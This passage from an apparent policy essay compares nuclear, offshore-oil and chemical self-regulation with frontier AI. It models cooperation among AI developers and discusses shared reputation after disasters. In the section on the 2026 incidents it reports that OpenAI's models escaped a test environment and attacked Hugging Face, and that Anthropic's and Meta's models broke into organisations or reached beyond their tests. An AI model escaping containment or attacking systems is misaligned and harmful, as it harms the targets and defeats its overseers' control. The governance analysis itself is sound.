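But some of this cohesion developed only after Three Mile Island. The Deepwater Horizon Commission quotes Rees's description of the industry before the accident, when each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". An industry that looks too divided for peer inspection might therefore become more cohesive after a serious accident, particularly if its companies do not compete for the same customers.

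### The attempt to copy INPO offshore

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 men and causing the largest oil spill in American waters. The Deepwater Horizon Commission thought oil companies had much the same reasons to police one another as nuclear utilities had after 1979. An accident at one company had damaged them all, and they could easily afford a safety institute. They also needed federal permission to drill, which the government could make conditional on membership in the institute.

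The Commission wanted such an institute to supplement regulation, not replace it. As a warning, it cited a voluntary 2004 programme in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, let large investment banks assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

But the Commission also saw several obstacles to copying INPO:

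- The industry ranges from global oil companies to small independents, and its members have less in common than nuclear operators do.
- Rigs move between locations and geological formations, and companies keep introducing new technology.
- Oil companies compete, so they would need assurance that cooperation on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.
- Inspectors on loan from one company might see another's trade secrets.

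An editorial in the trade publication Oil & Gas Journal agreed with this list and added that there can be more than one right way to drill a well. It still urged the industry to take the idea seriously, because inspection could improve safety and restore public confidence.

It is also less clear whom to inspect in oil drilling, because a nuclear utility runs its own plant but an oil company drills a well with the help of many contractors. On the Deepwater Horizon, BP was in charge of the well, Transocean supplied the rig and most of the crew, and Halliburton did the cementing. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that this division of work made it hard for anyone to see the risks of the whole operation. An inspection of a single company might therefore miss them too.

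The Commission insisted above all that the new institute be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes the industry's technical standards and lobbies for it. API had resisted a rule requiring companies to have a complete system for managing safety, and one industry representative told the Commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". In March 2011, two months after the Commission reported, API announced that it would run the new Center for Offshore Safety as part of its standards and certification arm. *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry* (24/7 Wall St., 2011) interpreted this arrangement as a way of saying that lobbyists would not be in charge.

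The Center works more like Responsible Care after 2005 than like INPO, whose approach would mean a team of peers spending two weeks on a rig. According to Environmental Expert's *Center for Offshore Safety (COS)*, it helps members carry out its programmes, makes sure third-party auditors meet the programmes' goals, and compiles safety indicators. *Safety first, safety always* (Winter, 2022), an article from API itself, describes the Center's work as supporting companies' safety management systems and sharing knowledge.

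Membership is also weaker. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, again called for an independent safety organisation with no lobbying role and suggested that the Center could become one, with compulsory membership for companies working in the Gulf (Oil & Gas Journal, *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization*, 2016). The Center's director replied, "We'd love for everybody to be a member" (Oil & Gas Journal, *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*). Companies outside can still use its tools, as he argued, but those most in need of inspection may be the least likely to volunteer for it.

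The Center has done some good. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, credits it with strengthening companies' management systems and spreading good practice, but faults it for not gathering enough safety data. A later report by the National Academies lists the Center among the many improvements since the disaster, but many of the others came from new government rules or a new regulator. The National Academies consider compulsory safety management systems potentially the most significant reform. The government imposed them after years of opposition from API.

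Frontier AI has fewer leading companies than either industry, which should make a joint inspection body easier to organise. But the companies compete directly for customers and staff, and no federal agency licenses their models the way the NRC licenses reactors.

| Feature | Nuclear power | Offshore oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Little when INPO began, because most utilities had regional monopolies | Rival oil companies, with many contractors | Direct rivals |
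| Technology | Fixed sites and a few known designs | Mobile rigs and varied wells | Fast-changing models, with many details secret |
| Safety standards | INPO's common objectives and grades | Common standards, mostly from API | Each company writes its own framework |
| Government permission | Federal licence for each plant | Federal leases and permits | No federal licence; California requires a published framework |
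| Joint body | INPO, with every operator a member | Center for Offshore Safety, part of API, with voluntary membership | Frontier Model Forum for sharing information; a standards body is in preparation |
| Who checks compliance | INPO staff and peers from other utilities, alongside the NRC | Third-party auditors and the federal regulator | Under the White House Accord, an auditor that each company chooses |

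## How many firms must cooperate

INPO covered 26 utilities in 2010, and the chemical industry's association had about 180 member firms. Frontier AI has perhaps five to twelve leading developers. If small groups cooperate more easily, AI developers start with an advantage, but its size depends on which of them an agreement has to include.

### Why small groups find it easier

The standard account of when groups cooperate comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that a group with a common interest will usually fail to act on it unless the group is small, or unless somebody forces its members to contribute or rewards those who do. Scholars before him had often assumed that such a group would act.

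Whether a firm will act alone depends partly on its size. None of the ten equal oyster growers would test, although one grower's $1,000 of testing was worth $2,500 to the whole bay. If one grower sold half the bay's oysters and could still test for $1,000, it would suffer half the losses from a poisoning scare. Testing would then be worth $1,250 to it, so it would test even if nobody else did. Olson's rule is that a member will pay for a common benefit alone if its share of the benefit is greater than the cost divided by the benefit to the whole group. Here the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 2,500, so any grower with more than 40% of the sales would test.

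The small growers then have even less reason to test, because they already get some protection without it. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small and thought it might help explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of NATO's costs. The large member also does less than would be best for the group, because it ignores what the others would gain.

A leading AI developer might similarly pay for safety research that its rivals can use. It is much less likely to delay its models when its rivals do not, because it would also lose customers to them.

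As a group grows, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to provide it for everyone, and agreement becomes harder to reach. Olson also described mid-sized groups, in which no member would provide the benefit alone, but everyone notices when one stops contributing. The others may then stop too, which gives each member a reason to continue. He thought theory could not predict what such groups would do. Frontier AI developers probably form a group of this kind.

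Self-regulation can work among a large number of firms when membership is compulsory. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and American brokerage firms must join it, as Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

Olson also explained why some groups need everyone to join and others do not. Companies lobbying for a tax cut can succeed without everyone's help, because those who stay out do not reduce the benefit to those who take part. Companies trying to keep prices high usually need every rival to join, because a single holdout can expand and take their customers. An AI safety agreement has features of both. Fewer accidents would benefit every developer, but customers who do not want to wait for a well-tested model may go to a company outside the agreement.

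Olson noted that a holdout does less damage if its costs rise steeply as it expands. An AI developer short of computing power may be in this position, because it cannot serve every customer who wants to switch to it.

### When it pays to keep an agreement

AI developers choose again with every new model whether to keep an agreement, so a company that breaks one gains now but may lose later. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* when the later loss is enough to deter a breach. They were advising the European Commission on companies that keep prices high without an explicit agreement, but their reasoning applies to other kinds of restraint.

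Suppose n firms split a prize of π equally in every period as long as they all cooperate. A firm that defects takes the whole prize for one period, after which cooperation ends and no firm earns anything. Each firm values a dollar in the next period at δ dollars today, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient firms.

A firm that keeps cooperating receives π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n and so on, which adds up to (π/n) ÷ (1 − δ). A firm that defects receives π. Cooperation therefore lasts only if

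(π/n) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.50 for two firms, 0.83 for six and 0.92 for twelve. It rises because each firm in a larger group has a smaller share to lose and more to take from the others. These thresholds are less demanding than they look, because if a period lasts a year and firms discount the future only at the rate of interest, six firms can cooperate at interest rates up to 20%, and twelve at rates up to 9%.

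The formula assumes that the firms are identical, that no new firm enters, that everybody sees a defection by the end of the period, and that the game has no known end. It shows only that cooperation is possible, since the same firms could compete from the start. Studies have found mixed evidence on whether real cartels are more common in industries with fewer firms.

Several of these assumptions fit AI badly. A developer that skipped safety work would probably win only some of its rivals' customers, which makes cooperation easier than the formula implies. But it would keep earning money after the agreement collapsed, which makes defection less risky. If each of six firms would earn half as much without the agreement, the threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.91.

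Cooperation is harder to sustain among unequal firms. A firm with a share s of the market needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep cooperating, so a firm with 5% needs 0.95. Inequality can help in Olson's account, because a large member may provide the shared benefit for everyone, but in this model it gives the smallest firm a strong reason to defect.

The assumption that the game continues may be the most important for AI. A developer might expect the race to end soon with one winner, for example because the first company to automate its own research would leave the rest behind. Ivaldi and colleagues model this as a breakthrough that drives the other firms out of the market. If the chance of a breakthrough is ρ in each period, firms multiply their discount factor by 1 − ρ, because the future in which they would benefit from cooperation may never arrive. For n firms, as *Repeated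 play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) also derives, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n) ÷ (1 − ρ).

Since δ cannot exceed 1, cooperation fails once ρ is greater than 1/n, however patient the firms are.

| Number of firms | Lowest discount factor, if the race never ends | Highest interest rate, if the race never ends | Highest chance per period of the race ending, for perfectly patient firms |
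|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 20% | 17% |
| 12 | 0.92 | 9% | 8% |

The real effect could be worse, because in the model defecting doesn't change a firm's chance of making the breakthrough, whereas an AI developer might cut safety work to improve that chance.

Cooperation would be much easier to sustain if developers reacted quickly to defections. A 17% chance over a year is only about 1.5% a month, so six developers that could respond within a month could keep cooperating even if they thought the race might well end in a few years. They would also have to notice the defection quickly. Ivaldi and colleagues considered collusion on research and development "very unlikely", partly because research is hard for rivals to monitor and its results are uncertain and slow to arrive.

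### Counting the developers

Six companies signed the White House Accord. Nvidia mainly supplies chips, but the other five, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, compete directly to build the most capable models. Five equal firms would need a discount factor of 0.80 to sustain cooperation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, and Thomas expects that a compulsory self-regulatory body would have perhaps a dozen members.

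Any count of the developers within a few months of the lead has to include Chinese developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives scores for leading models from Epoch's May 2026 data.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Signed the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
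| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 | Yes |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 | Yes |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155 | Yes |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 152 | No |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150 | No |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 150 | No |

All seven developers were within ten points of the top. The ranking is rough, since Epoch's margins of error for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 overlap and newer models have already replaced several of those ranked. xAI's Grok 4 scored about 147 and DeepSeek-V3.2, from a fourth Chinese developer, about 146. Those models date from July and December 2025, so both companies may also belong in the group. The group therefore has seven to nine developers, three or four of them Chinese, which gives a threshold of 0.86 to 0.89.

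The problem changes again if the agreement has to cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the models' parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral all release such models. OpenAI and Google do too, although OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored nine points below GPT-5, which came out two days later. For open models, the number of companies that sign may matter less than whether even one capable developer stays out, because a developer cannot recall a model from people who have already downloaded it and who are not parties to the agreement.

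Neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer has signed the White House Accord. But the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and Mistral backed the Paris pledge of November 2026. So far, more of the relevant companies have joined international agreements than have joined American agreements.

### How closely the followers follow

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, so the gap had not narrowed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index and calculates that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the score of a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

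The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference could come from outside companies running the open models badly during private tests. For cyberattack skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model.

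The developers differ more in computing power than these lags suggest. By Epoch's estimates, some of them speculative, OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and xAI used over 80 times as much as Moonshot to train Grok 4. Very few companies can spend on that scale. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Heavy spending seems necessary to lead the field but not to follow it closely.

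### Whether outsiders undo an agreement

On the optimistic reading, the relevant group is small enough to cooperate. The four highest-scoring developers in Epoch's May data have all signed the same document. If new dangers appear first in the most capable models, these companies have some control over when those dangers appear, and a lag of four to seven months gives everybody else time to prepare. For example, others could fix software weaknesses that a new model has found before an open model can find them too. Chinese developers with less computing power may also struggle to serve enough customers to tempt the leaders to defect.

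The pessimistic reading is that the followers are already capable enough to do harm and win business. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox, published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The commercial threat is also growing. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do much of the coding and other work that had earned Anthropic its revenue.

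Even the prospect of new competitors can weaken an agreement. In a version of the model by Ivaldi and colleagues, an outsider sometimes enters for one period and wipes out the profits from cooperating. With six firms, a 50% chance of entry in each period raises the threshold from 0.83 to 0.91, about what it would be with eleven firms and no outsiders.

Both readings are partly right, because they concern different things an agreement might achieve. Five American developers could plausibly agree on tests and safeguards that take a few weeks, since they would still be ahead afterwards. They would find it much harder to agree to a six-month pause, which could use up their entire lead over open models. The followers might also slow down if they depend on learning from the leaders' models, but the leaders could not count on that. No agreement among the leaders can keep a dangerous capability out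 of open models once other developers know how to build it.

### Whether cooperation becomes exclusion

A small group of powerful companies can also use a safety agreement to protect itself from competition. Olson observed that companies in a market want as few rivals as possible, whereas a group seeking a benefit everyone can share usually welcomes new members. AI developers have both motives. High barriers to entry would make it easier for them to maintain both a safety agreement and high prices.

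Thomas thinks this danger is manageable. Frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the additional cost of complying with safety rules would keep out few companies that could otherwise compete. He would require membership only from companies above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending, and would let the public and a government agency challenge rules that harm competition. He accepts that a body with so few members concentrates power, and wants independent directors and protection for whistleblowers. But he argues that the government could watch a dozen companies more closely than it watches thousands of brokers, among whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid.

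This is a good answer for companies trying to join the leaders by spending as much as they do. It is less convincing for developers of open models, which compete with far less computing power. A rule can also exclude them without being expensive to follow. For example, if every developer had to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release, a company that keeps its models on its own servers could comply easily, but one that publishes its models could not. There might be a sound safety reason for such a rule, but the leading companies would still profit from it.

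The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning will face this conflict of interest. While participation is voluntary, Meta and many open-source developers save some work by being left out of the first assessments. But if customers or governments later insist on the body's approval, three companies will have written the terms on which their rivals can sell.

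## Shared reputation and the part played by disasters

Even a handful of companies need a reason to restrain themselves. A shared reputation can give them one, because each company then stands to lose from its rivals' accidents as well as its own. How much a rival's accident hurts a company depends on how well outsiders can tell the two apart, and a disaster can quickly change that.

### Why outsiders blame a whole industry

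When contaminated spinach made Americans ill in the 2000s, sales of all salad products fell, including those of firms whose salad was clean. Barnett and King use the case to explain how blame spreads. The shoppers were behaving sensibly, because they couldn't inspect the farms, and firms that sell similar products tend to make them in similar ways, so a fault at one is some evidence of a fault at the others.

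In 1996 the economist Jean Tirole published a theory of collective reputations, in which outsiders who cannot clearly see what each member of a group does judge each member partly by the group's record. Newcomers can then suffer for what others did before they arrived. Tirole was writing about people within a firm, and management scholars later applied the idea to firms within an industry.

A company cannot always protect itself just by being careful, because some outsiders punish firms together even though they know that some are blameless. The US government could not work out which chemical companies had contributed to old toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. Campaigners often pick one famous company instead. Protesters over working conditions targeted Nike and Starbucks, although conditions at their rivals' suppliers were no better.

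Share prices can show how much one company's failure hurts its rivals. Jarrell and Peltzman found in 1985 that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

An accident at one firm can also help its rivals, since some of its customers may switch to them. The rivals' share prices reflect both this gain and the harm from shared blame. If those prices fall, investors must expect the blame to cost the rivals more than the new customers will bring in.

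### What a rival's accident cost chemical firms

Barnett and King asked whether Bhopal had made this kind of blame worse, and whether Responsible Care had then reduced it. They followed 735 firms with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000 and searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks at chemical plants and refineries. They kept 92 accidents that killed or injured someone, and left out Bhopal itself because it was so extreme.

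For each accident, they calculated every other firm's abnormal return, which is the percentage change in its share price over five days minus the change that would be normal given how the wider stock market moved. Suppose a firm's shares usually rise by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%. If the market rises by 1% in the five days after a rival's accident and the firm's shares rise by only 0.1%, its abnormal return is −1.1%.

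The table shows the average effect on other firms in the same line of business when an accident injured three or four employees, the typical number. The last column applies these percentages to a firm worth $10 billion.

| Period | Loss in share value | Loss for a firm worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% | $30 million |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% | $110 million |
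| After Responsible Care | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Firms that had an accident lost about 1.4% on average over the whole study. In the years after Bhopal, other firms lost nearly as much.

These numbers also show why a shared reputation alone does not make firms behave well. If one of six equally valuable firms has an accident and loses 1.4% of its value, and the other five lose 1.1% each, the firm at fault bears only about a fifth of the total loss. The fraction is rough because the two percentages cover different periods. The firm at fault would lose the same 1.4% even if outsiders could tell the firms apart perfectly. A shared reputation therefore gives the group more to gain from common rules without giving any one firm more reason to follow them.

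The evidence for the rise after Bhopal is weaker than for the later fall. Only 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal, probably because the newspaper search found few usable accidents from those years. Each of the study's 30,751 observations is one firm's share-price reaction to one accident, and hundreds of reactions to the same accident are not independent evidence.

Barnett and King tested whether the fall could have come from people gradually forgetting about Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change.

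Barnett and King take no position on whether losses of around 1%, which might seem too small, led the industry to write its code. They think firms feared what a much larger accident would do to them, and that the market's reaction to small accidents is a useful measure of whether the code worked.

### How a code can repair a reputation without changing conduct

In the pollution studies, Responsible Care's members did not cut their pollution any faster than other firms. Yet investors stopped marking down the whole industry's shares after each accident.

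Barnett and King looked for the reason by separating accidents at member firms from accidents elsewhere. Before the code, an accident at a firm in the trade association cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a firm outside it. This difference disappeared after the code was adopted. Members were no better protected than non-members when another firm had an accident. The code seems to have limited how far the damage from members' accidents spread, which helped every firm in the industry, including those that never signed.

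The most likely explanation is better communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising and improved an emergency centre that told fire crews about the chemicals they were facing. A city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, because he had seen the precautions and found the company open and honest. Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so this part of their account is plausible but untested.

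In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King called the code a success "from a financial perspective", but he worried that the public and regulators might give such schemes "undue credence". Firms adopted the code because they feared being blamed for each other's accidents. If tours and advertising are enough to remove that fear, the firms also have less reason to do the harder work of policing one another.

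A kinder interpretation is that members had really become safer. Investors could then have inferred less about the remaining plants from one accident, and share prices should have moved less. Investors were reacting to accidents, the area where Responsible Care has its best evidence of success. But the evidence that accidents fell is shaky, and share prices cannot show whether the public was well informed or merely reassured.

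King's list of what makes such schemes work includes credible penalties, third-party checks, open information, and outsiders who know enough to reward good schemes and punish bad ones. The early code had almost none of these.

It is also unclear why firms paid for a code that helped non-members just as much. Some scholars point out that chemical companies are one another's best customers, so large firms could press their suppliers to take part. Barnett and King found only anecdotal support for this. AI developers have similar ties. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also relies on Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These suppliers could in principle insist on safety standards, but a supplier that competes with its customer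 would have obvious motives to abuse that power.

### Industries that waited for a disaster and some that did not

A disaster changes how people interpret later events. After Bhopal, a manager at Monsanto complained that even a minor spill made the front page. Barnett and King quote two psychologists, Slovic and Weber, on why some accidents cause much more alarm than others. A train crash may kill many people but cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains. A small incident in a system they do not understand can have enormous consequences if they take it as a sign of worse to come.

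Disasters change managers' minds too. Companies can know for years that they depend on each other without doing anything about it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives an example from nuclear power. Congress amended the law in 1975 to make every operator help pay for a major accident at any American plant. This gave the operators a direct financial stake in each other's safety, but they founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout suggests this was partly because nobody had to pay until an accident happened.

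Existing studies are weak evidence that industries regulate themselves well only after a disaster. Researchers mostly study famous schemes, such as INPO and Responsible Care, and then look back for what caused them. They will nearly always find a disaster this way, and they leave out industries that had a disaster and did little, as well as those that acted without one.

The oil industry belongs in the first group. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, an Amoco executive recognised that the companies shared a reputation, complaining that the public had painted his company "with the same brush" as Exxon. Yet the industry still had no equivalent of INPO when the Deepwater Horizon exploded 21 years later, and afterwards it created only a voluntary centre inside its own trade association.

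Hotel owners at Niagara Falls agreed to limit development because they saw that too much building would spoil the view that brought in their guests. Ingram and Inman (1996) found that the agreement made nearby hotels more likely to survive. No disaster had happened before the agreement, but the owners could all see what they stood to lose, and new buildings were easy to notice.

Biologists also acted early. In 1974, before anyone had been harmed, a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research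 in the United States, issued guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow.

Asilomar is a popular precedent for AI self-regulation, but the scientists there had an easier task than AI developers do. They competed for discoveries, not customers, and their research pause lasted only months. They also had a funder that could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the rules.

Companies that make DNA to order are a closer match for frontier AI developers because they are commercial rivals. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders for the DNA of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. No attack using made-to-order DNA had forced them to do this. The weakness is that a customer rejected by a member can try a supplier outside the consortium.

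So an industry can act without a disaster. It probably helps if the firms can picture the harm clearly and the precautions interfere little with their business. But these three cases are well known because they went fairly well, so they cannot show how often such early efforts fail.

### The incidents of 2026

Frontier AI had its first widely reported accident of this kind in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when the models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had carried it out.

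Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI hack was just the beginning, Hugging Face warns*. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in the test joined in. The breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences. Booth points out that it could have been much worse if the target had been a hospital or a power grid.

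Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Meta said a model had reached outside its test environment.

OpenAI quickly paused some of its training, and the UK's AI Security Institute began to study how the agents had behaved. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for compulsory independent testing and compulsory disclosure of safety incidents, according to Patria.cz's *Autonomní agent AI se při bezpečnostním testu vymkl kontrole, uvedla OpenAI*, a Czech report that draws on Reuters. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told reporters that developers and government testers needed ways to contain and monitor their models and to warn anyone the models harmed, none of which existed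 yet.

The White House Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and included a clause on stopping models from hacking. The Paris pledge in November included early warnings, one of Moussouris's requests. It is hard to say how much the incidents contributed to either agreement, because the companies were also under political pressure for other reasons. But the order of events fits the usual pattern, in which rivals agree on rules soon after something goes wrong.

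### A Three Mile Island or a near miss

Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths. It mattered because it changed people's minds about the whole nuclear industry, so the number of people hurt in these incidents is a poor guide to whether they resemble it. Barnett and King noted in 2008 that American regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since the accident. Trout describes how Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima strengthened anti-nuclear movements in countries where no accident had occurred, including Germany and Switzerland.

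In one respect, the attack on Hugging Face looks like the start of something similar. It was a modest event involving a technology that few people understand, and many took it as a sign of worse to come. Muncaster (2026) reported in Infosecurity Magazine that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" to the world. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called it a "wake-up call" for the technology industry.

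The commercial damage, however, seems small so far. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, analysed a $965 billion valuation of Anthropic before the company published its prospectus. In late October, three months after Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that investors were expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion. Many things affect a valuation, so this doesn't show that the incidents cost Anthropic nothing. But nothing has happened to AI developers comparable to the aftermath of Three Mile Island, when nuclear companies could not get new plants approved.

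Trout wrote in December 2025 that AI had not yet had the kind of rare, severe accident that could damage the whole industry, and that still looks right. The 2026 incidents harmed Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, but for the AI industry as a whole it is fair to call them near misses.

Near misses can help or hurt self-regulation. They warn companies about a danger while the damage is still small, and the 2026 incidents did at least make developers discuss a specific problem in public. But a company that has several incidents and loses few customers may conclude that more of them would do its business little harm. The nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island was far more substantial than the Accord, which created no joint inspection body.

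The next serious accident may come from outside the companies that signed. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told reporters that people could carry out attacks like the one on Hugging Face with technology available outside the leading laboratories. His company had seen similar results without the latest models. If an outsider's model caused a disaster, the public might still blame the companies it knows.

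### Whether outsiders tell AI developers apart

Americans are wary of AI in general. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% said that AI was bad for society, 73% saw a high risk of it hacking secure computer systems, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In an AP-NORC poll the same month, 64% said that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's interest.

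These polls fit the idea of a shared reputation, but they don't prove it. The questions were about AI or its leaders as a group, so people couldn't say they trusted one company more than another. The polls also don't show that the incidents caused the distrust. In 2025, before any of the incidents, Trout was already describing general public pessimism about AI.

Public disapproval may also hurt AI companies less than it hurt nuclear ones. Half of the respondents in the October poll said that AI was good for them personally, even though most thought it was bad for society. People can resent an industry and still use its products. The resentment is more likely to hurt developers through politics, for example when residents oppose new data centres. Anthropic appears to take this seriously. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, citing anonymous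 sources from CNBC, reports that the company planned to list public hostility as a key risk in its prospectus. Much of that hostility is towards AI and its data centres in general, so Anthropic cannot remove the risk by behaving well.

Customers know more than the general public about individual companies, at least on everyday matters. Trout argues that consumers can judge a chatbot's ordinary reliability quite well because there are published tests and many reviews. A business that builds an AI system into its operations has a harder time, because the consequences may be difficult to foresee and the model's complexity and rapid changes make it very hard to assess fully.

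This suggests that AI developers have separate reputations for common faults but share one for rare disasters. Customers can switch to another company's model if the one they use writes bad code, but if a model shut down a power grid, they would have little way of knowing whether other companies' models were any safer.

The government has distinguished between developers, though not on the basis of safety. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August but that an appeals court upheld the label in September.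 Anthropic has warned investors that, whatever the courts decide, the dispute could seriously harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases. No other developer seems to have suffered from it, and some may have gained business. However, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers.

Investors' views are difficult to determine. Barnett and King's test needs share prices, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when the July incidents came to light. Google and Meta did, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so their share prices are a poor measure of their AI models' reputation. PitchBook expected bad news in either OpenAI's or Anthropic's prospectus to affect the other company immediately. This suggests that investors see the two as similar businesses, but PitchBook was discussing profit margins, not safety.

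Once both companies are listed, researchers can measure how an accident at one affects the other's market value. A fall would suggest shared blame, and a rise that investors expected customers to switch, in which case companies would have less reason to help their rivals become safer.

### Selling safety as a point of difference

Some developers try to profit from being seen as safer. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic presents itself in its prospectus as taking a different approach from a typical company. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says safety is central to the company's brand. He also expects failures by AI agents to lead to legal claims, tighter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers.

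A company with such a brand has more to lose from its own accidents. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors its brand and finances could suffer if it failed to manage safety risks. The company also warned that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that its own efforts could not remove.

The July incidents show how fragile this kind of distinction can be. Anthropic might have gained from the contrast with OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, but it disclosed its own break-ins nine days later. To outsiders who had assumed the two companies were much alike, this would have seemed like confirmation.

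To prove that it is safer, a company needs a signal that careless rivals cannot copy. Barnett and King use the economics of signalling to list four requirements for a scheme that provides one. Joining must be too expensive for poor performers, and good performers must gain more from it than they pay. Someone independent must check which firms comply, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms.

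AI meets the last of these reasonably well, because customers can switch, but it does badly on the others. Any company can publish a safety framework, and those that sign the Accord choose their own auditors. The planned standards body could help by certifying auditors, but only if it is willing to refuse some of them.

Insurance might provide a better signal, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a company's safety. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the idea, points to several insurers that already cover AI products. But as of 2025 these policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe. Insurance may therefore help customers compare developers on ordinary failures but not on the worst ones.

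Trout wants the government to require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others before a disaster happens, much as nuclear operators do through NEIL.

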